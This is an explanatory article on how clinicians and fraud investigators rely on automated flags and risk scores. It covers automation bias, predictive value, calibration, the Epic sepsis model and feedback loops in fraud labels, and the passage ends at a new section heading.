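# Relying on automated answers in medicine and fraud detection: errors, overconfidence and accountability

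## What does it mean to rely on an automated answer?

An automated answer is a label, score, flag or piece of text that software produces by interpreting data about a case. Hospitals use such software to help read scans and to estimate patients' risks. Banks and public agencies use it to pick out payments and claims that may be fraudulent. In most of these settings, a person sees the answer before it has any consequences, and that person relies on the answer when they act on it. Psychologists, doctors, computer scientists and lawyers study how often the answers are wrong, whether people notice the errors, and who is responsible when nobody notices them.

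Two invented cases illustrate what it means to rely on an automated answer. In the first, a radiologist is reading screening mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. On one image, the software has drawn a box around a small pale patch and suggested category 4, which means "suspicious" on the scale radiologists commonly use. The radiologist had taken the patch for overlapping normal tissue. She can call the woman back for more tests or give her the all-clear.

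A benefits officer opens the file of a man who receives housing support. A red banner shows "high fraud risk" and a score of 87 out of 100, but no reasons. The officer can stop the payments, ask the man for bank statements, or dismiss the flag.

Both of them are looking at a conclusion rather than a measurement. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) distinguishes laboratory analysers, which supply a value for the clinician to interpret, from newer systems, which supply the interpretation. The fraud banner is the same sort of conclusion, and the officer may never see the data behind it.

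### Four kinds of system

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs a category, or a score for each possible category. Its developers train it on images that experts have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels. They do not write a description of what a tumour looks like. The user sees a box, a coloured patch or a suggested category. Software that marks suspicious places while a clinician examines an image or video is called computer-aided detection (CADe).

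A statistical risk score is usually based on a record. In a hospital, the record might contain a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results, and the score might be an estimated chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a bank, the record contains transactions, and the EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, lists their amounts, frequencies and counterparties (who is paying whom) as inputs. The user sees a number, a colour or an alert. Some fraud scores come from models trained on past cases of proven fraud. Others measure only how far a payment departs from the customer's habits, so a high score means that the payment is unusual but not necessarily fraudulent.

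In rule-based data matching, a programmer writes a rule, such as "list every claimant whose declared income is more than 10% below what the employer reported to the tax office", and software compares the two databases and lists the mismatches. This requires no machine learning and often no statistics. The officer may see both figures or only a notice that they differ. The rule can work as its programmer intended and still flag an honest person, because two people share a name or the databases cover different months.

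A large language model (LLM), such as the model behind ChatGPT, takes in text and increasingly images, such as a question, a case history or a set of claim documents. It builds a reply piece by piece from patterns it learned by training on a large body of writing. The user sees fluent prose, usually with no score attached. Some products combine an LLM with a model that does produce a score. For example, a bank may use a statistical model to score its payments and have an LLM explain to an investigator why a payment looks odd.

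### From a score to a flag

A score becomes a flag when it reaches a threshold. Suppose an agency's software scores 10,000 claims from 0 to 100. It flags 200 of them if the threshold is 80, and 900 if the threshold is 60. Claims that score 79 and 80 hardly differ, but a threshold of 80 flags only the second. An officer who sees the flag without the score cannot tell whether the claim scored 80 or 99.

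Someone chose that threshold, perhaps because the agency has enough investigators for 200 files. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also flag more honest people. Mammography software involves the same trade-off between missed cancers and needless recalls. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, which data cannot settle. In data matching, the 10% tolerance acts as the threshold. How much a flag proves also depends on how common fraud is among all claims, which the banner doesn't show.

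### Accepting and rejecting

An automated answer may be right or wrong, and the person may accept or reject it. That makes four outcomes:

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | The radiologist recalls a woman who has cancer | The officer dismisses a flag on a fraudulent claim |
| **The answer is wrong** | The officer stops payments to an honest claimant | The radiologist clears a healthy woman despite the "suspicious" label |

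Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Either is easy to reduce by making the other worse. A fraud officer who dismisses every flag never overrelies on the software, but also dismisses the flags that are correct. So we learn little from how often people follow the software unless we also know how often it was right.

When the officer decides, she does not know which row of the table she is in. Sometimes a biopsy or a successful appeal later reveals the answer, but often she never finds out. A fraudulent claim that she approved may leave no trace, so everyday records are likely to understate underreliance in fraud work. Researchers avoid this problem by giving people cases whose true answer is already known.

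Where the answer is a number, acceptance comes in degrees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathology experts, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the software suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the advice, so the weight given to it is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. In earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, although going halfway would generally be rational when the advice is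 well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The weight measures how much someone relied on the advice, not whether they should have.

Sánchez proposes a conceptual continuum of how clinicians use software. At one end, the clinician forms a view first, treats the software's output as one more piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. At the other, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. Nobody has sorted real clinicians into these two groups or shown that either approach affects patient outcomes.

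### Reliance without trust

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is something a person does. They often go together, but either can occur without the other. A benefits officer may distrust a fraud score and still stop the payments, because dismissing a flag requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click. A radiologist may trust her software but not rely on it for an image where the tumour is obvious.

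*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flight task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

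Afterwards the students guessed that the aid's instructions had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they had followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them. The joystick demanded constant attention, and some students may have obeyed the aid because checking the gauges took effort they could not spare. That explanation seems plausible to me for busy professionals as well as students, and it would mean that a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to what people do under a heavy workload.

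Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Rosbach and colleagues cite older work by Lee and Moray, who found that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A trainee who has little trust in the software may still rely on it if she trusts her own eye even less.

### Automation bias

Skitka's experiment was part of a research programme she ran with Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist then working with NASA. The aviation industry had blamed many accidents on human error and had responded by automating more of the cockpit. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the automated aids were also creating a new kind of error, and they called the cause automation bias. They argued that people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of watching and checking carefully. When the cue is an answer, automation bias is the tendency to accept it and discount evidence against it.

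Relying on an automated answer leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong answer, as when a fraud officer stops a man's payments although a payslip in his file clears him. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour because the software drew no box around it. She takes the missing box to mean there is no tumour, and nothing on the screen prompts her to question that. In fraud detection, an omission error can happen without anyone making a visible decision, because nobody opens the files the software leaves unflagged.

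Skitka could measure omissions directly because the students without an aid faced the same events. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for those working alone. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Had it failed more often, they could have done worse overall than the students working alone.

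Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition treats the bias and the overreliance as the same thing, but a person can accept a wrong answer without bias. For example, an officer might check a wrong flag carefully, find forged documents that seem to confirm it, and act on it. For similar reasons, Rosbach and colleagues count only what researchers call negative consultations, in which a person first judges a case correctly and then gives way to wrong advice. Without a record of that first judgement, researchers cannot distinguish people whom the software misled from those who would have made the mistake anyway.

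The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds the bias in experts as well as novices and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

### Opacity

The officer who sees only a score of 87 also cannot follow the steps by which the system reached it, a problem called opacity. Image classifiers and LLMs are opaque because their output comes from a vast number of learned values, and a full print-out of those values would not give the radiologist a single reason she could weigh. A data-matching rule may fit on one line and be just as opaque to the officer if her agency keeps the rule secret or her screen shows only the result. So a system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. LLMs will produce reasons on request, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

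People are opaque as well, a comparison Rosbach and colleagues make in passing. A senior colleague may be unable to explain why a scan "looks wrong". Some answers can still be checked without knowing how they were reached. The radiologist can examine the patch inside the box without knowing why the software drew it, and the officer can ask for bank statements. A sepsis score is harder to check, since there may be nothing to see until the patient gets worse. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe an answer that one can neither follow nor check.

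In the United States, the opacity of medical software can affect how it is regulated. Software that gives health professionals recommendations can fall outside the rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

### How common these systems are in 2026

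Radiology has the most reliable figures. According to 2025 census data from every UK radiology department, 75% use AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% use it to help pick out features on scans (Royal College of Radiologists, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*).

American doctors use AI more for paperwork and reading than for diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes physicians who were unsure which applications their practice offers.) According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical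 Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 AI-enabled devices on its list in September, none of which runs on a large language model (LLM). Doctors who consult an LLM are therefore using a tool that the FDA has not authorised as a device.

Garvey, Zhang and colleagues' *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 58% were at least piloting it for fraud detection. Opacity was named as a risk by 56% of regulators and 37% of firms. In Britain, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms surveyed use AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes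 that most of the AI agents these firms have deployed recommend an action and leave the decision to a person.

There seems to be no comparable count for benefit agencies, and a single agency's statement can be ambiguous. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development told a member of the public in July that it does not currently use AI models or automated systems to detect benefit fraud (*Official Information Act request*, 2026). The request had specifically asked about data matching, but the reply does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the ministry does no such matching or does not regard it as automated fraud detection.

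## How much does a flag or a risk score prove?

The benefits officer with the red banner on her screen knows that the software flagged the claim. She also needs to know what share of flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent. This share, called the flag's positive predictive value, depends on how well the software separates fraudulent claims from honest ones and on how common fraud is among all claims.

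Two numbers describe how well the software separates them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy or honest cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are true cases. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the three:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

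The formula divides the share of all cases that are both true and flagged by the share of all cases that are flagged, including false alarms.

### Two worked examples

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Radiologists who read mammograms with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. These figures describe the radiologists and the software working together, so the flag in this example is a recall for further tests. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to Sánchez, and doctors diagnosed a further 1.55 per 1,000 before the next round or within two years, for a total of 795 per 100,000.

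| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | 640 | 1,488 | 2,128 |
| **Not recalled** | 155 | 97,717 | 97,872 |
| **Total** | 795 | 99,205 | 100,000 |

Only about 30% of the recalled women (640 of 2,128) have cancer, although the radiologists wrongly recall just 1.5% of healthy women. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 125 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large group. A recall still raises the probability that a woman has cancer from about 1 in 126 to almost 1 in 3, while an all-clear lowers it to about 1 in 630.

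Suppose a bank's software checks a million card payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent payments (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the honest ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Someone who confuses "the software flags 90% of frauds" with "90% of flags are frauds" will overestimate the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent more than tenfold.

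Odds make the two examples easier to compare. Dividing the sensitivity by (1 − specificity) gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a true case is to be flagged than an innocent one. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The bank's software has a likelihood ratio of 90, so odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The ratio for the breast-screening recall is about 54. The bank's flag is stronger evidence, but the flagged payment is still probably honest because card fraud was much rarer to begin with. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, the same software would produce 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so almost half its flags would be correct.

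Overall accuracy doesn't show how much a flag proves. The bank's software classifies about 99% of payments correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time and would catch no fraud.

A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the software's. Suppose the bank contacts every customer whose payment it flagged, and this check also has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It would confirm 810 of the 900 frauds and wrongly confirm about 100 of the flagged honest payments, so 89% of the confirmed flags would be correct. An investigator who only rereads the data behind the score adds much less, because whatever caused the false alarm may also mislead her.

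### Moving the threshold

Nobody can choose sensitivity and specificity separately for a given model, because both change when the threshold moves. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, software scored 13,896 mammograms from 1 to 10, and 1,254 of them were from women with breast cancer. The table shows what each of three thresholds would have flagged.

| Flag every mammogram scored | Cancers flagged | Other mammograms flagged |
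|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,002 (79.9%) | 1,153 (9.1%) |
| 9 or 10 | 1,085 (86.5%) | 2,308 (18.3%) |
| 8, 9 or 10 | 1,119 (89.2%) | 3,381 (26.7%) |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 catches 83 more cancers and adds 1,155 false alarms, about 14 for each additional cancer caught. Lowering it again to 8 catches 34 more and adds 1,073 false alarms, about 32 for each. Catching one more cancer may well justify 32 unnecessary second looks.

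The researchers had deliberately included an unusually large share of cancers, about 9% of the sample, and 46% of the mammograms that scored 10 showed cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure would be about 7% in a population with the Swedish base rate. The predictive value from such a test set is therefore a poor guide to ordinary screening, even when the sensitivity and specificity are accurate.

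### False alarms and attention

At the invented bank, an investigator who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 92% of the time. She would learn from experience that flags are usually false alarms and become less attentive to them. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue.

The problem is worse when software scores the same person repeatedly. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the model's second version at four health systems. At a threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to review or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats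 for eight hours after the first, but this doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

False alarms can also lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics and avoidable transfers to intensive care, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Counts of alerts measure the burden on staff, but finding out how much that burden dulls their attention requires observing the staff themselves.

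### Calibration

Some software displays a probability instead of a flag. This score is well calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Suppose a hospital's software estimates a 20% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients. If about 200 of them develop it, the score is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 do, the software overstates the risk fourfold.

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged, because the order of patients stays the same, but the scores would then be too low. A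 model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be well calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to examine.

Calibration matters when a doctor uses a risk score to decide whether to treat. If she thinks missing a case of sepsis is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat whenever the risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A stated risk of 20% is above that threshold, but if the software overstates risk fourfold, the patient's real risk is 5% and the doctor should wait.

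Many scores are not probabilities. The benefits officer's 87 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of fraud, and the same score can mean different things in different places. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in Georgia. When a large language model states its confidence as a percentage, researchers can also test its calibration by checking, for example, whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

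### Predicting the wrong thing

A score can be well calibrated and still mislead because it predicts something other than what its users care about. A well-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra care. Its developers trained it to predict what a patient's care would cost, treating spending as a stand-in for illness.

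In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a risk score used to select patients for a health care programme, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital. The programme automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th for consideration, according to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. In the very-high-risk group, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

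The cause was unequal spending. According to Healthcare Dive, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year before they entered such programmes. If two women have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease but one has trouble getting appointments, her care will cost less. The algorithm correctly predicts her lower cost and therefore ranks her below the other woman for help they need equally.

In a simulation that removed the disparity, Black patients' share of the extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained a new algorithm to predict health instead of spending, which cut the number of chronic conditions missed in Black patients from nearly 50,000 to 8,000, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Both results come from calculations on existing records, so the effect of such a correction on patients' health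 is unknown.

The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so comparing its predictions with later bills would not have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes this point and argues that conventional validation would have passed the model. To find the error, someone had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness in each group. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes that developers and health systems make that comparison before they use an algorithm, by linking insurance claims to clinical records.

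The comparison may not need much data. In September 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* described a method for choosing between possible training targets, such as total costs and active chronic conditions, and tested it on the same problem with only 1,024 patients. The method still depends on having a better target available. Recorded diagnoses are also imperfect because, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns, they can reflect a clinician's judgement or a patient's access to care. A patient who never sees a doctor may have both low bills and few recorded illnesses, even if she is ill.

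### Shortcuts

Developers can choose the right target and still end up with a model that predicts it from the wrong features. Suppose doctors at a skin clinic place a ruler beside any mole that worries them before photographing it. Most of the clinic's photographs of cancers will then include a ruler. A classifier trained on those photographs can score well by detecting rulers, because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

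Researchers call this shortcut learning. If the developers test the classifier on other photographs from the same clinic, the rulers are there too, so its overall accuracy looks excellent. But when a family doctor photographs a melanoma without a ruler, the software rates it as harmless. The developers could find the shortcut by testing photographs from another clinic, or by photographing the same moles with and without a ruler.

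Medical records contain similar shortcuts. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Software that uses those orders can predict sepsis accurately because the doctor has already suspected it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports this pattern in an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,000 hospital patients. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment, but by then the warning was of little use. For predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. Some of those predictions still came after clinicians had begun tests or treatment, and excluding them lowered the AUC to about 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

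### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose electronic record software many American hospitals use, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but hospitals had little independent evidence of the model's performance until Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021.

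They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63 and the calibration was poor. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
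| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83%, giving a likelihood ratio of just under 2, compared with 54 for the breast-screening recall. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have needed to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they acted only on each patient's first alert.

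The correct alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. An early warning could have helped these patients most, and there was only one of them for every 38 alerts.

The gap between Epic's figures and the hospital's came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at about the time they noticed it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded scores recorded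 after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he considered its definition less useful to hospitals and patients.

Epic objected that the researchers had set the threshold low, which would likely produce more false alarms. The threshold was within the range Epic recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably have added to them. It would also have left the AUC at 0.63, since the AUC covers every possible threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths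 among people with sepsis. This evidence deserves more weight than the objection about the threshold because it concerns what happened to patients, but an association alone cannot separate the effect of the software from that of other changes in care.

Doctors and nurses could not have worked this out on the ward because, as Sánchez notes, they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population. Among 100 typical patients, about seven would have sepsis, and a doctor would see about 18 alerts, two of them correct. The false alarms would not stand out, because doctors expect some from any warning system. When the model misses a case, no alert appears, so a doctor who makes the diagnosis herself has no reason to think about the software. If an alert arrives after she has ordered antibiotics, she may even take it as confirmation that the software works.

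Keeping a tally would not have helped her much. If the model caught two of her seven patients with sepsis, she could not rule out bad luck, because a model with a sensitivity of 60% would catch two or fewer out of seven about 10% of the time. The hospital could have measured the model's sensitivity by following all its patients, including those without alerts.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across the four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With both set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, roughly double the old version's figures. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only the time before clinicians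 showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

These predictive values count each patient once, from the first score above the threshold. Of all the 15-minute scores above the threshold, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. A hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist needs the per-patient values, while a nurse who receives each alert separately needs something closer to the per-score figure.

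The new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour of a hospital stay without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour before a blood count was available, and the researchers excluded them from the study. They also counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt clinicians to do both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the alert more likely to look correct. The researchers thought this was unlikely to have had a large effect, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced and the hospitals had used alerts before. They did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

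Epic reported that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, while 95, representing 731 hospitals, used the new one.

### When the population changes

The same model can work at one hospital and fail at another. Patel and colleagues collected results for the first Epic sepsis model from ten health system sites outside the original Michigan validation and found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Cancer treatment, for example, can disturb the same blood results that signal an infection.

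Under Bayes' rule, a higher base rate is certain to make a flag more reliable only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A hospital with more sepsis may also have patients whose sepsis is harder to recognise. Among the hospitals that used the second version of Epic's model, Michigan had more than twice the sepsis rate of MetroHealth in Cleveland, but its alerts had a predictive value of 13%, compared with 20% at MetroHealth. The model wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis in Michigan and 4% in Cleveland.

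An average can also hide differences between groups of patients within one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* reports that image classifiers in radiology and dermatology sometimes perform worse for people with darker skin, even when overall accuracy is high. If these patients make up 5% of the test images, a sensitivity of 60% for them and 90% for everyone else gives an overall sensitivity of 88.5%.

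A software update can change the scores that the same patients receive. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of one mammography system. The newer release gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. A clinic that installs the update and keeps its old threshold therefore changes which mammograms it flags, perhaps without noticing.

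Fraud adds a further difficulty, because the people committing it can change their methods once the old ones stop working. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model since 2021 to assess requests for advance benefit payments. After almost five years it acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected and needed retraining, as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

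### Fraud labels from past investigations

Retraining requires new labels, which are hard to get in fraud detection. An undetected fraud may leave no trace, so an agency has reliable labels only for the people it investigated.

Suppose an agency pays benefits in two districts, North and South. Each has 10,000 claims a year, and 2% of them are fraudulent. The agency can check 1,000 claims a year, and for historical reasons it checks 800 in North and 200 in South, chosen at random within each district. It then trains software on the results, treating every unchecked claim as honest.

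| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent claims each year** | 200 | 200 |
| **Claims checked in year 1** | 800 | 200 |
| **Frauds found in year 1** | 16 | 4 |
| **Claims checked in year 2** | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Frauds found in year 2** | 20 | 0 |
| **Frauds on record after two years** | 36 | 4 |

After the first year, North appears to have four times as much fraud as South, because the agency looked there four times as often. The software ranks claims from North as riskier, and in the second year the agency sends all its investigators there. North now has nine times as many recorded frauds as South. When the agency retrains the software, the new data seem to confirm the old pattern.

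Only 2% of the software's flags were correct, the same rate the agency would have achieved by choosing people at random. The yearly totals don't reveal any harm, because investigators found 20 frauds in each year. But all the checks were in North, mostly on honest people, and the 200 frauds in South went undetected.

Training only on claims that someone has checked would solve this example, because the checks within each district were random. But real investigators often follow tip-offs or hunches. If those produced a fraud rate of 10% among the few checked claims in South, the software would now rank South as the riskier district, which would again be wrong. The dependable remedy is to check some claims at random every year, whatever their scores. These checks would show that the districts have the same fraud rate and how much fraud the software misses. The drawback is that investigators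 must spend time on people whom nobody suspects, most of whom are honest.

This could happen at Britain's benefits department, where a model sends only the highest-risk requests for advances to an employee for review. That alone does not prove that a loop has formed, which would also depend on how the department chooses its training data and whether it makes random checks. In *Code and Consequences*, a legal study of benefit fraud systems, Gilman (2026) argues more broadly that such software learns from data shaped by past discrimination and wrongly accuses marginalised people more often. Unequal investigation could be one cause, even if the software never uses race or income.

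Research cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* found that hospitals do not order laboratory tests, such as the lactate test used in suspected sepsis, equally for all groups. An untested patient has no abnormal result on record, so software trained on those records may underestimate the risk for similar patients.

### Disclosure rules in the United States

Individual users can seldom see these errors, so hospitals need information about the software they buy. In 2023 the federal government introduced a requirement for "model cards", which describe a predictive tool and the data behind it. The requirement applied to developers of certified health record software and took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive.

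The government is now withdrawing the requirement. A final rule published in October removes the model cards, along with documentation and annual review duties, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, and advises developers to check what customer contracts and other laws still require of them.

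A separate federal rule from 2024 prohibits healthcare organisations from discriminating through the decision tools they use. They had until May 2025 to comply, though the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear. After a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, HHS, the federal health department, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination, but its statement does not mention decision tools.

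## How often do clinicians follow a wrong automated answer?

Researchers measure how often clinicians follow wrong automated answers by giving them test cases in which the software gives some wrong answers. The results vary widely. In some experiments, most readings were wrong when the software was wrong, while in others clinicians rarely gave up a correct judgement. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers measured and what they used for comparison.

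### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports an experiment that closely resembles the invented case of the radiologist and the "suspicious" label. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the usual scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

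| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column doesn't show how well the radiologists performed on their own. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged not testing anyone without the software. The 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated 50% of the images correctly unaided, help and harm account for 30 points each. If they would have rated 70% correctly, help accounts for 10 points and harm for 50.

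Even when the screen showed the right category, the radiologists chose a different one for about one image in five. A wrong rating does not always lead to a wrong decision, since a radiologist who gives a tumour a 5 ("highly suggestive of malignancy") instead of a 4 will still send the woman for a biopsy. But the inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that made an image seem more suspicious than it was, which in a clinic could lead to needless recalls and biopsies.

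### Cancers the software missed

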